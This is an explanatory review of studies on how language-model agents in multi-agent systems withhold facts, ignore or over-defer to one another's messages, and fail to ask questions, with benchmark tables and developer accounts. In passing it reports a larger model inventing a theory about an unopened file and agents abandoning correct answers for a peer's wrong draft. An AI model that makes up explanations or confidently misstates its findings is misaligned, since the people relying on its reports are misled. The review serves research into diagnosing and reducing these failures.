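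A correct minority answer can be suppressed without being ignored. The other agents may have considered it and found the explanation unconvincing, or the agent that gave it may have changed its own mind. The initial majority was right in 38.7% of debates, about twice as many as had a correct minority, so an agent with nothing else to go on had some reason to side with the majority. Some of those majorities were presumably unanimous, which weakens the comparison. Stated confidence was little help in deciding whom to believe. It rose by 10.5 points to 89 out of 100 in debates that ended wrong, and by 5.5 points to 93 in those that ended right.

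Errors were most frequent in the second round, when the agents first saw one another's answers. Agents later ignored a correction in 16.5% of debates with premature consensus, about 1.6 times the rate at the same stage in other debates. Pitre and colleagues caution that this order of events doesn't establish that premature consensus caused agents to ignore corrections.

The researchers also compared teams that differed in one respect, on the same questions. Access to retrieved documents cut the failure rate on two multi-fact datasets from 74.6% to 36.4%. Increasing the team from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures. Team size, roles, the presence of a supervisor and the choice of model had no detectable effect on how often agents ignored corrections. These results give no evidence that rearranging a team reduces ignored input, though a small effect could have gone undetected.

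### What the messages contain

Chun and Ahmed (2026), in *What Do Agents Communicate?*, studied what agents normally write to each other, which failure labels don't show. They examined 41,330 traces from five systems of three agents each. In two systems, each agent revised the previous agent's solution. In another two, all the agents answered independently, read the other answers and revised. In the fifth, two agents argued opposite sides before a judge. The tasks were mathematics, question answering and code reasoning, and the agents ran on two 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5.

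Two researchers sorted the content of 400 sampled traces into five categories: answers, reasoning, verification, references to another agent's work, and statements that an answer is unchanged. GPT-4o then labelled the full collection. Its kappa with the human labels on a held-out sample was 0.88.

Most responses contained reasoning, usually more than 90% of them. References to other agents varied far more. In the two-sided debates, 21% to 50% of responses explicitly referred to another agent's work. When agents revised their own answers after reading everyone else's, the share was about 1% or less on question-answering tasks. The instructions probably account for much of this difference, since an agent told to criticise an opponent has to mention what the opponent wrote. An agent can also adopt another's answer without acknowledging it, so a missing reference is weak evidence that the agent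 ignored its input.

The researchers refined the categories until no new ones emerged, and none of the final five covers questions, which suggests that agents seldom asked each other anything. Every agent had the complete problem, so they had little need to ask. For the same reason, the categories can't show whether agents pass on facts that others lack.

Chun and Ahmed also removed one category at a time from the messages and reran the tasks. Some of the published effects cannot be changes in accuracy over all tasks. For one system on code tasks, baseline accuracy is 34.88% and removing "unchanged" statements adds 70.42 points, which would bring the total to 105%. For another, removing references lowers accuracy on question answering by 31 points, although only 0.09% of responses contained one, at most about six responses across 706 tasks. Perhaps these effects cover only the runs in which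 the removed category occurred. A separate tally by task looks more reasonable. Removing reasoning changed 5.7% of outcomes from success to failure, and removing references changed 4.8%.

Their proposed remedy requires every agent to include reasoning and verification, and every agent after the first to refer to earlier work. The software returns an incomplete response for revision up to three times. The remedy rescued up to 86% of the tasks in one group, but those tasks had failed only after the researchers removed part of the messages. Among tasks that had also failed with the messages intact, it rescued an average of 4% to 30%, depending on the model and the type of task. Some of these might have succeeded on a second attempt anyway, as some failed runs did when Huang and colleagues replayed them without a correction.

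### Workflows built on platforms

Many companies build agent systems with little code. On platforms such as Dify and Coze, a developer draws a workflow by connecting the output of one ready-made part, such as a language model, tool or condition, to the input of the next. Ma, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Failure Root Causes in Platform-Orchestrated Agentic Systems*, collected 307 failures from ten such workflows, including travel assistants and market research programs.

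Users had publicly posted only 14 of the 307. The researchers produced the other 293 by running the workflows on test inputs, so the collection is closer to a benchmark of platform-built systems than to a record of how people use them.

Three annotators sorted the failures into 16 causes, none of which matches any of the four failures. Most causes lay within a single agent. Limits of knowledge or reasoning accounted for more than 50 failures, as did badly designed prompts. Faults in the workflow between agents were less common, and the most frequent were missing input checks and unreasonable dependencies between parts.

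There are two reasons not to read this as evidence that such agents communicate well. First, the developer's connections largely determine what each agent receives. If a necessary fact never reaches an agent, the fault may lie in those connections, and the annotators would have recorded it as a dependency or prompt problem. Second, Ma and colleagues attribute each failure to the earliest error whose correction would have rescued the run, so when two agents both contribute to a failure, only one error is counted. Under that rule, the Phone Agent's failed login would probably receive the one label, and the Supervisor's failure to ask a question would not be counted.

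The rule does make the labels testable. The researchers repaired the labelled cause and reran the workflow. For three of the causes, more than 90% of runs then succeeded. Some repairs also fixed failures with a different label, so the causes are not entirely separate.

They also deliberately introduced faults, one at a time. When they gave a workflow conflicting context, 67.6% of runs failed, but most of those ran to the end and returned a poor result. When they made two agents' tools or interfaces incompatible, 86.5% failed, and most of those stopped outright. A developer who investigates only crashes will therefore tend to miss failures from conflicting context.

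Language models were poor at finding the causes. The best of six, DeepSeek-R1, identified 13.0% correctly without the list of causes and 33.6% with it. The models often spotted a later error but could not trace it back to the original one. This counts against using an LLM judge to decide which agent's silence made a run fail, but not against LLM judges in general, because tracing a cause is harder than noticing a failure.

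### Developers' own accounts

Two companies published accounts of their experience a day apart in June 2025. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes the research feature of the company's Claude models, in which a lead agent plans the work and subagents search in parallel. It reports that the lead agent at first gave short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

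The subagents acted on an unclear instruction, but this may not be an unasked clarification, because they may have been unable to ask. Anthropic adds that the lead agent waited for its subagents to finish and could not steer them while they worked, and that the subagents could not coordinate with one another. If they also couldn't ask the lead agent questions, the only remedy was a better instruction. Anthropic's developers therefore taught the lead agent to specify an objective, an output format, suitable tools and sources, and the limits of each task.

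They also saw early agents distract each other with too many updates, the opposite of withholding. Any fix that makes agents share more has to avoid this, because a fact buried in irrelevant messages may be no more useful than one that never arrived.

The other account comes from Cognition, which makes the programming agent Devin. Its co-founder Yan (2025) argued in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* that agents working in parallel make conflicting assumptions because none sees what the others are doing. In his hypothetical example, two subagents build parts of a copy of the game Flappy Bird. One makes a background in the style of Super Mario Bros., and the other makes a bird that doesn't match it. jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), a host's account of a session with Yan, compares the loss of information between agents to a game of telephone.

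The Flappy Bird case is invented, so it only illustrates the argument, but Yan also gives a real example. In 2024, many programming tools, including Devin, had a large model describe a change to the code and a small model carry it out. The small model often misread slight ambiguities in the description and made the wrong edit. By 2025, developers more often had a single model do both jobs, which removed the exchange. Yan's general advice was to use one agent where possible and otherwise to give each agent the full trace of the earlier work.

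Ten months later, Cognition was selling a multi-agent system. *Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026) describes a manager Devin that divides a large task among child Devins. Yan reports that agents wrongly assume they share information with their children, and that subagents do not, by default, send their manager messages meant for other agents on the team. This is a first-hand report of withheld information in a commercial product. Yan blames training, in which models have not had to communicate this way. That is a reasonable guess from someone whose company trains models, but he presents no experiment that tests it.

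Yan also reports unasked questions. Cognition let a small, fast model, SWE-1.5, consult a larger one when it needed help, but SWE-1.5 was poor at recognising when to ask and what to ask. When the larger model needed the contents of a file that SWE-1.5 had never opened, it often made up a theory when it should have told SWE-1.5 to read the file and come back. Yan notes that Anthropic has since launched a similar experiment, in which its smaller models consult its larger ones.

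Cognition's Devin works with a second agent that reviews its code and finds an average of two bugs per proposed change. The pair did best when the reviewer started with none of Devin's context, which complicates the advice to share everything. Yan thinks a long context makes models more likely to overlook important details, and that a reviewer without the original instructions is freer to question them. Devin then uses its knowledge of the user's wishes to decide which of the reported bugs to fix. A count of ignored messages would include the reports it rejects for good reason, even though it gave them due weight.

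Neither Cognition nor Anthropic says how many runs it examined or how many contained a withheld finding or a misread instruction, so their accounts can't be used to calculate a rate. Both companies also chose what to report. Cognition argued for single agents while it sold one, and Anthropic's article promotes a product that beat a single agent by 90.2% in the company's own evaluation. Both describe problems that their developers had noticed and, in many cases, already reduced. To protect users' privacy, Anthropic monitors how its agents interact without reading individual conversations, which is unlikely to reveal what a message left out. The accounts are good evidence that these failures occur outside the laboratory, but very weak evidence that a failure they don't mention is absent or rare.

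### The counts together

The rows below count different things, so a higher percentage in one row does not mean that the failure is more common there.

| Source and system type | Models | Unit counted | Labeller | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cemri and colleagues, version 3: seven systems for programming, mathematics and general tasks | GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and others | Failure labels, from 1,642 traces | o1 | Withheld information 0.85%; ignored input 1.90%; unasked clarification 6.80%; mismatch 13.2% |
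| Cemri and colleagues: two imitation software companies | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, CodeLlama-7B | 400 runs | o1 | Withheld information 0.5%; ignored input 24%; unasked clarification 9%; mismatch 37% |
| Pitre and colleagues: failed debates | Open-weight, 3 to 120 billion parameters | 3,211 failed debates | GPT-5.4-nano, with a human check on 200 | Poor information sharing 0.9%; ignored input 4.9% to 62.1%, depending on the category |
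| Pitre and colleagues: successful debates | Open-weight, same range | 500 successful debates | GPT-5.4-nano, without the outcome | Communication errors of any kind 34.6%; wrong framing kept after a correction 8% |
| Pitre and colleagues: correct minorities | Open-weight, same range | All debates analysed | Comparison of first and final answers | Suppressed 13.5%; prevailed 5.8% |
| Chun and Ahmed: five three-agent systems | Two versions of Qwen2.5-32B | Agent responses, from 41,330 traces | GPT-4o | Explicit reference to another agent 0% to 50%, depending on system and task |
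| Ma and colleagues: ten platform-built workflows | Those configured in each workflow | 307 failures, one cause each | Three human annotators | No separate category for any of the four failures |

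## Experiments that divide the facts among agents

Agents often fail to pool facts that researchers have divided among them. On HiddenBench, a set of 65 tasks that test this, groups of agents chose correctly 30.1% of the time, while single agents with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. Strong models lose accuracy mainly because the decisive facts don't come up in discussion, while weaker models also choose wrongly after receiving every fact. The tasks probably exaggerate the problem, partly because the agents aren't told that their facts differ.

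### Hidden profiles in human groups

Stasser and Titus introduced the hidden-profile task in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), a study of human groups. Some facts go to every member and others to one member each. The shared facts favour a wrong option, so the group gets the wrong answer if it votes before discussion or averages its members' preferences.

Suppose four agents must choose between options A and B. A has three merits that all four know. B has one merit that all four know and four more, each known to one agent. Each agent sees A ahead by 3 merits to 2, although the pooled facts put B ahead by 5 to 3.

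If each agent mentions its private fact with probability 0.7, independently of the others, all four facts are mentioned in 0.7⁴ = 24% of discussions. Three are enough to put B ahead 4 to 3, and at least three are mentioned in 4 × 0.7³ × 0.3 + 0.7⁴ = 65% of discussions. When only two are mentioned, the two agents that withheld theirs each count their own fact as well and see B ahead 4 to 3, while the other two see a tie.

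Shared facts are much more likely to come up, because any of the four agents can mention them. If each agent again has a 0.3 probability of omitting a given fact, a shared fact goes unmentioned in only 0.3⁴ = 0.8% of discussions. A group can therefore dwell on what everyone already knew even if no member prefers those facts.

Human groups discuss substantially more shared than unique information, according to a 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod that Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) summarise in *Consilience*. The meta-analysis also found that groups with divided facts were significantly less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had the full information. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) attributes the incomplete sharing to limits on time and effort. More sharing may not be enough to improve decisions. Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026) note in *Rare,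 Relevant, and Still Wrong* that a language model that facilitated the discussion in the 2025 study led people to share more, but their decisions did not improve.

### How HiddenBench was built

Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, adapted the design for language models. In one of their tasks, four agents decide where to evacuate a village. All of them know that West City has hotels ready, that East Town offers shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill. One agent knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth knows that a massive fire has blocked the truck. The right answer is North Hill, which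 still has a driveway.

The private facts here work in pairs, since a high river becomes an obstacle only when the dam opens. Three of the four facts were enough in the tally of merits, but this task requires all four. When Li and colleagues had GPT-4.1 generate more tasks, they instructed it to make every private fact necessary. If each fact is shared independently with probability 0.7, a group of four gets the facts it needs 24% of the time when all four are required, compared with 65% when any three are enough.

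Li and colleagues wrote three of the 65 tasks, adapted five from experiments on people, and kept 57 of 200 that GPT-4.1 generated. They ran each generated task ten times with every agent given all the facts and ten times with the facts divided among the agents, and recorded the agents' choices before any discussion. They kept a task if agents with all the facts were right at least 80% of the time and agents with divided facts were right at most 20% of the time. Most tasks have three options, so 20% is worse than guessing, and a task could pass only if its shared facts misled the agents. They did not use choices made after discussion to select tasks, so the selection did not guarantee that groups would fail.

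The researchers also gave their own three tasks to 96 people, who chatted in groups of four for 15 minutes and earned money for right answers.

| | Divided facts, before discussion | Divided facts, after discussion | All facts, before discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 agents | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

People made less use of a full set of facts than GPT-4.1 did, but they were better at pooling facts divided among them. Discussion closed 54% of the gap between the first and last columns for people and 31% for GPT-4.1. The exact difference is uncertain because there were only 24 human groups.

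### Models, group size and prompts

The 15 models came from OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families. Before discussion, agents with divided facts were right 8% to 22% of the time, depending on the model. Discussion helped Gemini 2.5 Pro agents most, raising their accuracy from 21.7% to 67.1%, but made no difference for GPT-5-Nano. After discussion, Gemini 2.5 Pro was still 31 percentage points below its accuracy with all the facts, and GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning was 75 points below.

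Li and colleagues conclude that neither a model's size nor its accuracy when given all the facts reliably predicts how well its agents pool facts divided among them. The GPT-5 models did not substantially outperform the smaller and older GPT-4.1-Mini. Gemini models did better as a family, so training may matter more than general ability. These models date from 2025 or earlier. Imel and colleagues found the same problem with a newer model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with groups reaching the right majority decision in 24.6% of HiddenBench discussions.

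The set-up also has a large effect on scores. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* reports that two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, scored about 64% on HiddenBench before any special training, twice the average of the 15 models. Comparing scores from different papers is therefore not a reliable way to rank models.

Li and colleagues varied the group size in experiments with GPT-4.1. The last column below is calculated rather than measured, and assumes one necessary private fact per agent, each mentioned with probability 0.7.

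| Agents | Tasks | Right before discussion | Right after discussion | Chance that every private fact comes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 16.7% | 51.4% | 34% |
| 4 | 58 | 7.2% | 32.1% | 24% |
| 5 | 5 | 11.6% | 18.0% | 17% |
| 6 | 5 | 8.7% | 28.3% | 12% |
| 7 | 5 | 1.7% | 2.3% | 8% |

Larger groups generally did worse, although groups of six did better than groups of five. Li and colleagues warn that adding agents amplifies the failure. But each added agent also brings another fact that the group needs, so accuracy would fall even if agents in large groups were just as forthcoming. Groups of different sizes also worked on different tasks, with only five tasks per size.

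Longer discussions did not solve the problem. On the three hand-written tasks, GPT-4.1 agents were right 10.8% of the time after 5 rounds, 23.3% after 15 and 13.3% after 20. The drop between 15 and 20 rounds may be noise, since there were only three tasks. Telling the agents to be cooperative, constructive or conflictual, or to reason step by step, left accuracy at about 26% or lower.

### Facts never voiced and facts not combined

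A group can fail because a member never shares a fact, or because the members hear the fact and still choose wrongly. Li and colleagues separated these two causes on 18 tasks by adding everything each agent knew to its first message. Imel and colleagues ran a similar test on all 65 tasks by giving every fact to a separate reader, which ran on the same model as the group, and asking it to decide.

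| Study and model | Ordinary discussion | All facts delivered | Gain from delivery, in points | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: GPT-4.1 | 3.7% | 92.6% | 88.9 | 7.4% |
| Li and colleagues: Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.3% | 98.2% | 80.9 | 1.8% |
| Imel and colleagues: DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 24.6% | 89.7% | 65.1 | 10.3% |
| Imel and colleagues: Qwen2.5-7B | 23.6% | 70.3% | 46.7 | 29.7% |
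| Imel and colleagues: Llama-3.1-8B | 31.8% | 61.5% | 29.7 | 38.5% |

Giving the three stronger models all the facts removes most of their failures. The two small models still get 30% to 38% of the tasks wrong when they have every fact. Better sharing therefore addresses only part of the problem for a developer using a small model.

The accuracy gained through forced disclosure is an upper limit on the accuracy lost to unvoiced facts, because forced disclosure also puts every fact in the first round, in full, before the agents have committed themselves. It would therefore also help where an agent in an ordinary discussion mentioned the dam only in passing, after the others had settled on West City. Gemini 2.5 Flash probably had some failures of this kind. When Li and colleagues added an agent that only summarised what the others had disclosed, Gemini's accuracy rose from 17.3% to 71.3%, though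 GPT-4.1's rose only to 24.1%.

The ordinary scores in the first two rows are also oddly low. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55.0% on the full benchmark, three times its score on these 18 tasks. The sample may have been unusually hard, or the discussions may have been shorter. With 55.0% as the baseline, the gain from delivery would still be large, at about 43 points.

Directly counting the facts that agents mention would be better evidence, but the available counts disagree. Imel and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash agents stated only 1.7% of private facts in full. They searched for matching text, and the agents were told to write only one or two sentences, so the count must have missed many facts that agents paraphrased. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* reports much higher disclosure rates on HiddenBench: 68.5% for Qwen3-8B, 24.5% for Qwen3-4B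 and 9.9% for Gemma-3-4B.

The two Qwen3 models were almost equally accurate, although one apparently disclosed nearly three times as many facts as the other. Either the count of disclosed facts also misses paraphrases, or groups can solve many of the tasks without all the facts that the designers thought necessary.

The same paper provides a rough check on LLM judges. Averaged over the three models, agents left about two thirds of the private facts undisclosed. If the tasks have similar numbers of private facts, at least two thirds of the discussions left out one or more. Yet a judge using the MAST definitions marked withheld information in only 18.5% of conversations. The comparison isn't exact, because that figure also covers two other sets of tasks, where withholding may be rarer. Still, it suggests that the judge missed many cases, which there was already reason to suspect from the low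 counts in the Berkeley traces.

An agent can also have all the facts and weigh them badly. Imel and colleagues studied this with CrossProfile, a set of 60 decisions with 12 facts each. Five facts support the right option, three favour a rival and four are irrelevant, so the right option always leads by the same margin. They varied only which facts were shared and which were private, then gave a reader all 12 facts, each tagged with the agents who had stated it.

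The reader did worse when the supporting facts were private than when they were shared, by 21 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 14 for Llama-3.1-8B, although who held the facts should have made no difference. In the classic hidden-profile arrangement, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was right 72.8% of the time with the tags and 97.2% without them. The model evidently treated a statement made by four agents as stronger evidence than a statement made by one, even though all four had received it from the same source.

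That habit isn't always harmful. When the shared facts were the useful ones, removing the tags lowered Qwen's accuracy by 10.6 points. In ordinary work, agreement among agents that have each checked something is good evidence, but the reader couldn't tell such agreement from four repetitions of the same briefing.

### Data and puzzles split between agents

Hidden-profile tasks require a judgement, so an agent has to recognise which facts matter. In other experiments, it is obvious that each agent needs the others' data.

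*Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divided the data for 30 computing tasks, such as finding a maximum or sorting a list, among 2 to 100 agents. On average, 36.9% of agents gave the right answer with DeepSeek-V3.1, 16.9% with GPT-OSS-120B and 8.2% with Qwen3-Next-80B. A single agent with all the data usually did better. On the hardest third of the tasks, one GPT-OSS-120B agent scored 80.0% when given as much data as two agents normally share, while two agents scored 41.0%.

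The results for large teams are harder to interpret because the total amount of data grew with the team. With enough data for 50 agents, the single agent's score on the hardest tasks fell to 26.7%, and the 50 agents scored zero. Having to coordinate lowered the team's score, but much of the decline from two agents to 50 would also have happened with one agent working alone.

Liu and colleagues examined the logs of 301 runs, 153 of them successful. In 112 runs, an agent submitted its answer before hearing from enough of the others. One such agent had contacted only 28 of 100 agents and answered 208 instead of 114. In 90 runs, the agents ended with different answers. In 86, the researchers confirmed from the logs that the agents had received all the data but still computed a wrong answer, in one case 619 instead of 620. A run could have more than one of these faults.

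The 86 runs are good evidence that agents received facts but did not combine them. The 112 early submissions are harder to classify. Messages sent in one round arrived only in the next, so an agent that answered too soon could miss a fact that its holder had already sent or meant to send. In such cases, the remedy is for the receiver to wait or ask.

Liu and colleagues also treat nearly right answers as evidence that agents combined the facts poorly. On the easiest tasks, 88.0% of DeepSeek-V3.1 agents came within a set tolerance of the right answer, but only 62.0% got it exactly. This is weaker evidence than the logs, because an agent that lacks a few numbers can also produce a nearly right total.

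Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, gave two agents complementary halves of a puzzle and let them exchange messages up to 50 times. The 32 puzzles included finding paths, answering questions about relations and assigning items under constraints. They define the collaboration tax as the score of one agent with the whole puzzle minus the score of two copies of the same model with half each. The single agent could also check and revise its answer, which makes the comparison fairer to the pair.

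Across the 11 models Sun and colleagues tested, the weakest lost about half of their single-agent score, and the loss shrank steadily as models became more capable. Two copies of GPT-5 scored 0.93 out of 1, two copies of GPT-4.1-nano scored 0.35, and a mixed pair scored between 0.71 and 0.76. Capability helped more clearly here than in Li and colleagues' experiments. One likely reason is that Sun and colleagues told their agents that the facts were split between them, so a capable model could work out what to send.

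An LLM judge read the conversations and checked whether each pair made only claims that its information supported, asked each other specific questions, set out the facts from both halves before deciding, and had the receiving agent recompute the answer. Successful pairs did all four more often. Setting out the combined facts was the best single predictor of a small loss. Questions mattered most in the constraint puzzles. In the other tasks, agents often sent their whole half unprompted, which suggests that pairs there more often failed because they didn't combine the facts.

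The judge's labels don't prove that these omissions caused the failures, because a pair that is already failing may stop stating its facts. Four human annotators agreed with the judge fairly well on the first three behaviours (Cohen's kappa of 0.67 to 0.73) and less well on recomputing (0.51).

### Opinions in place of facts

Agents can also lose information by exchanging conclusions when their partners need the underlying facts. In an example from *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026), one agent knows which of two connector types a customer ordered, and another knows which type arrived. If both types are equally likely, each agent correctly puts the chance of a match at 50%. The agents learn nothing by exchanging these estimates, but they can determine whether the connector matches the order by exchanging the types.

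Chu and Shen measure the loss as

Δ = H(Y | S, P) − H(Y | S, U)

H is the uncertainty that remains about the outcome Y. S is the information all agents share, P is the set of their probability estimates, and U is all their private evidence. In the connector example, the estimates leave one bit of uncertainty and the evidence leaves none, so the loss Δ is one bit. The loss is zero when agents hold independent readings of the same thing, such as separate sensors on one machine, and the estimates are combined with a correction for the information the agents share.

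On 60 matching problems that also involved capacity and temperature, combining the agents' estimates gave 44 right answers, while passing on the specifications gave all 60. Two of the three models tested had reported their estimates exactly, so their wrong answers came from sharing estimates instead of specifications, not from bad arithmetic. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026), which uses a maze that agents see from different views, calls exchanging only proposed actions a natural choice where communication is limited. The connector example shows how much this kind of restriction can reduce accuracy.

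Sometimes an agent can't know which fact is needed until another agent tells it. In a second task, one agent had an error code and another had a manual with a yes-or-no decision for each code. With messages limited to 64 tokens (short pieces of text), the agent with the manual could not send every entry in the standard format, and the team answered 74 of 100 questions correctly. When the agent with the code spoke first, both Qwen3.5 models tested answered all 100 correctly.

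Even in this simple exchange, a smaller model, Gemma-4-E4B, left the code out of its message in 32 of 50 cases, although sending it was the agent's main job. The team gave 35 right answers, about what it would get by guessing whenever the code was missing, since the 18 cases with a code plus half of the other 32 make 34. *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry* (2025) found a related problem in puzzle-solving pairs, which did worse when the two agents differed in their abilities to ask for and share information.

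Chu and Shen also tested a case where no information was missing, by compressing a manual of 1,024 entries to fit into one message. Qwen3.5-27B answered 22 of 25 questions correctly when it could use 4,096 tokens for reasoning, and all 25 when it could use 32,768. Some failures to combine facts may therefore occur because the model has too few tokens for reasoning, which a developer can fix by raising the limit, though this takes more compute.

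### Whether the tasks overstate the problem

The main objection to HiddenBench is that nobody tells the agents that their facts differ. On average, each task has about four shared facts and one private fact per agent, and an agent can't tell which of its facts is private. Each message is only one or two sentences long, so the agent has to choose which facts to mention. If it picked two of its five facts at random, it would include the private one only 40% of the time. It seems harsh to call that omission poor cooperation, although the fact is still withheld.

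Li and colleagues tested the objection with GPT-4.1 on their three hand-written tasks. Accuracy was 20% to 23% under ordinary instructions, 36.7% when agents were told that their facts differed, and 46.7% when they were told to share all their information. Agents that had all the facts from the start reached 73.3%. Telling agents that their facts differed therefore closed roughly 30% of the gap between ordinary instructions and full information, and telling them to share everything closed about half. Three tasks and one 2025 model are weak evidence for either estimate, and other remedies tried on HiddenBench, such as Babu and colleagues' controller for directing the discussion, need separate assessment.

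The collaboration-tax results support a similar conclusion, because agents that knew about the split still lost accuracy, but the strongest models lost little. Not knowing about the split therefore explains part of the HiddenBench result, and perhaps most of it for strong models.

HiddenBench may still be realistic. Yan reports that Cognition's agents also wrongly assumed that other agents had the same information they did, so a deployed agent may know no more about what its partners lack than an agent in these experiments does. But a developer, unlike the experimenters, is free to tell the agent what its partners don't know.

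A second objection is that the shared facts in HiddenBench always mislead and the private ones always help. Imel and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly 91.3% of the time when given only the private facts, 5.6% when given only the shared ones, and about 35% when given no facts. A group could therefore do well on the benchmark by distrusting shared facts, which would be a bad rule elsewhere.

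In most real tasks, the shared facts presumably point to the right answer more often than not. When they do, an agent that withholds a private fact does no harm to the decision, because the fact would only have confirmed it. Agents in real use may well withhold private facts as they do in these experiments, but the 30.1% accuracy can't be generalized to them, because it depends on every unsaid fact being one that would have changed the answer.

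## Experiments on whether agents use what others tell them

In the painter problem described earlier, an agent reviewed a peer's correct answer of 49 hours and still answered 14. In the transcript that Cemri and colleagues published, the agent rated its confidence in the review at 10 out of 10, although the only fault it found was that its peer had written 35 as 7 × 5.

The agent evidently read the message, because its review repeats most of it. But its answer was the same before and after the message arrived. A trace can show that an agent discussed a message, but to find out whether the message affected the answer, a researcher has to compare the run with one in which the message was absent or different. Experiments that do this show that agents often use messages. They also show that agents can make the opposite mistake from the one in the painter problem, by giving up a right answer for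 another agent's wrong one.

### How to measure the use of a message

The basic method is to run the receiving agent again with the message deleted, replaced or corrupted, and see whether its output changes. Deleting the message tests whether it has any effect. Replacing it with irrelevant text of the same length tests whether the content matters, rather than just the added length. Corrupting it, for example by reversing its conclusion, tests whether the receiver follows what the message claims.

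The runs must be identical except for the change being tested. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026), which studies agents that exchange internal numerical states, holds the receiver's context, model, prompt and method of generating output fixed. It also requires every path between the agents other than the message to stay the same. If the agents also share a file, a fact deleted from the message might still reach the receiver through it. *SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026) reruns the receiver from a saved point under five conditions: the original message, a masked one, neutral text with the same number of words, a changed sender label, and delivery after the receiver has committed to an action.

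The irrelevant message is an important control because models change their answers for many reasons. In *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?* (2026), some receivers got a message written for a different question. On MMLU-Pro, a hard general-knowledge test, these receivers in the largest of the three model pairs changed 151 answers from wrong to right, 127 from right to wrong, and 257 from one wrong answer to another. A researcher who didn't know the message was irrelevant might have credited it with 151 corrections.

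Tests with corrupted messages can also understate how much an agent relies on what others tell it. *Thought Branches* (2025) edited models' reasoning and found that hand-written sentences had almost no effect, while sentences the same model had generated in that context often changed its decision. The models tended to ignore or overwrite text that didn't fit. Nobody has shown this for messages between agents, but a receiver that resists an artificial error might still accept one that another agent made naturally.

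### Ignoring and deferring

Readers learn little from even a clean comparison if it reports only how many answers changed. Suppose a receiver would answer 60 of 100 questions correctly by itself. Another agent's message contradicts it on 40 questions, and the message is right on 20 of these and the receiver on the other 20. The two agree on the remaining 60. The table shows four ways the receiver could respond.

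| Receiver's behaviour | Right messages adopted, of 20 | Wrong messages adopted, of 20 | Answers changed | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores every message | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Defers to every message | 20 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Adopts half at random | 10 | 10 | 20 | 60 |
| Adopts only right messages | 20 | 0 | 20 | 80 |

The last two receivers change the same number of answers, although only one of them uses the messages well. Final accuracy isn't enough to tell receivers apart either, since the first three all end with 60 right answers. A study therefore needs to measure separately how often the receiver accepts a right message when it would have been wrong alone and how often it accepts a wrong message when it would have been right alone.

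### One message, right or wrong

The most detailed experiment of this kind is in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). One agent drafted an answer, and a second agent received the draft along with enough evidence to solve the task, such as the relevant passages or a description of a database. The second agent also did each task three times without the draft, and the researchers counted the task as solvable if the agent answered correctly at least twice. They tested five models as the second agent on five sets of tasks, which covered database queries, reading comprehension and questions that combine facts from several passages. GPT-4o-mini wrote most of the drafts.

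The published counts for one pairing, with GPT-4o-mini also as the receiver on 150 database queries, can be rearranged into the groups that matter.

| | Draft right | Draft wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver right without the draft | 41 tasks, 1 answer lost | 17 tasks, 11 answers lost |
| Receiver wrong without the draft | 17 tasks, 14 answers corrected | 75 tasks, none corrected |

The receiver accepted the correction in 14 of 17 cases and gave up its own right answer in 11 of 17. With so few cases, the difference could be chance, so there is little sign that the receiver could tell good drafts from bad ones. Its total number of right answers rose only from 58 without the draft to 60 with it.

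Across all 25 pairings of receiver and task set, the draft changed the receiver's answer from right to wrong on 297 of 2,667 solvable tasks (11.1%). The highest rate was 32%, for the model Kimi K2.6 on database queries. These percentages understate how often a wrong draft misleads the receiver, because they also count tasks where the draft was right. In the pairing described earlier, the published rate is 12 of 58 (21%), but it rises to 65% when only wrong drafts are counted. For the same receiver on HotpotQA, a set of questions that combine facts from several passages, the rate rises from 13% to roughly 38%.

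Gong and colleagues checked 82 of the cases in which a receiver lost a right answer after seeing the draft, and in 77 of them the new answer matched the draft's wrong one. They also gave some receivers a second attempt without showing them the draft. On the database queries, GPT-4o-mini lost 17 right answers after seeing the draft and only 2 on a second attempt without it, so most of the losses didn't come from reconsidering alone.

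The results were similar when the researchers reversed the draft's conclusion but kept its citations and format. In all 11 pairings, accuracy fell when they made a right conclusion wrong and rose when they made a wrong one right. When they changed only the final answer and the sentence stating it, the effect was significant in four of nine pairings, so the supporting argument evidently matters too.

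On the four task sets other than reading comprehension, the draft significantly lowered the receiver's total score in 13 of 20 pairings, although in theory extra information can't harm a decision-maker who is free to ignore it. Most of these pairings had receivers stronger than GPT-4o-mini, and these receivers had more right answers to lose and less to learn from its drafts. This matters to anyone who has a cheap model draft work for a better one.

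Disregarding every wrong message would also be a mistake. In another test, where Kimi K2.6 wrote the drafts, 22 of its wrong drafts improved the receiver's answer. In 86% of these, the right answer appeared somewhere in the draft's reasoning despite the wrong conclusion. Simply counting wrong drafts as errors to resist would overlook the useful information the receiver found in them.

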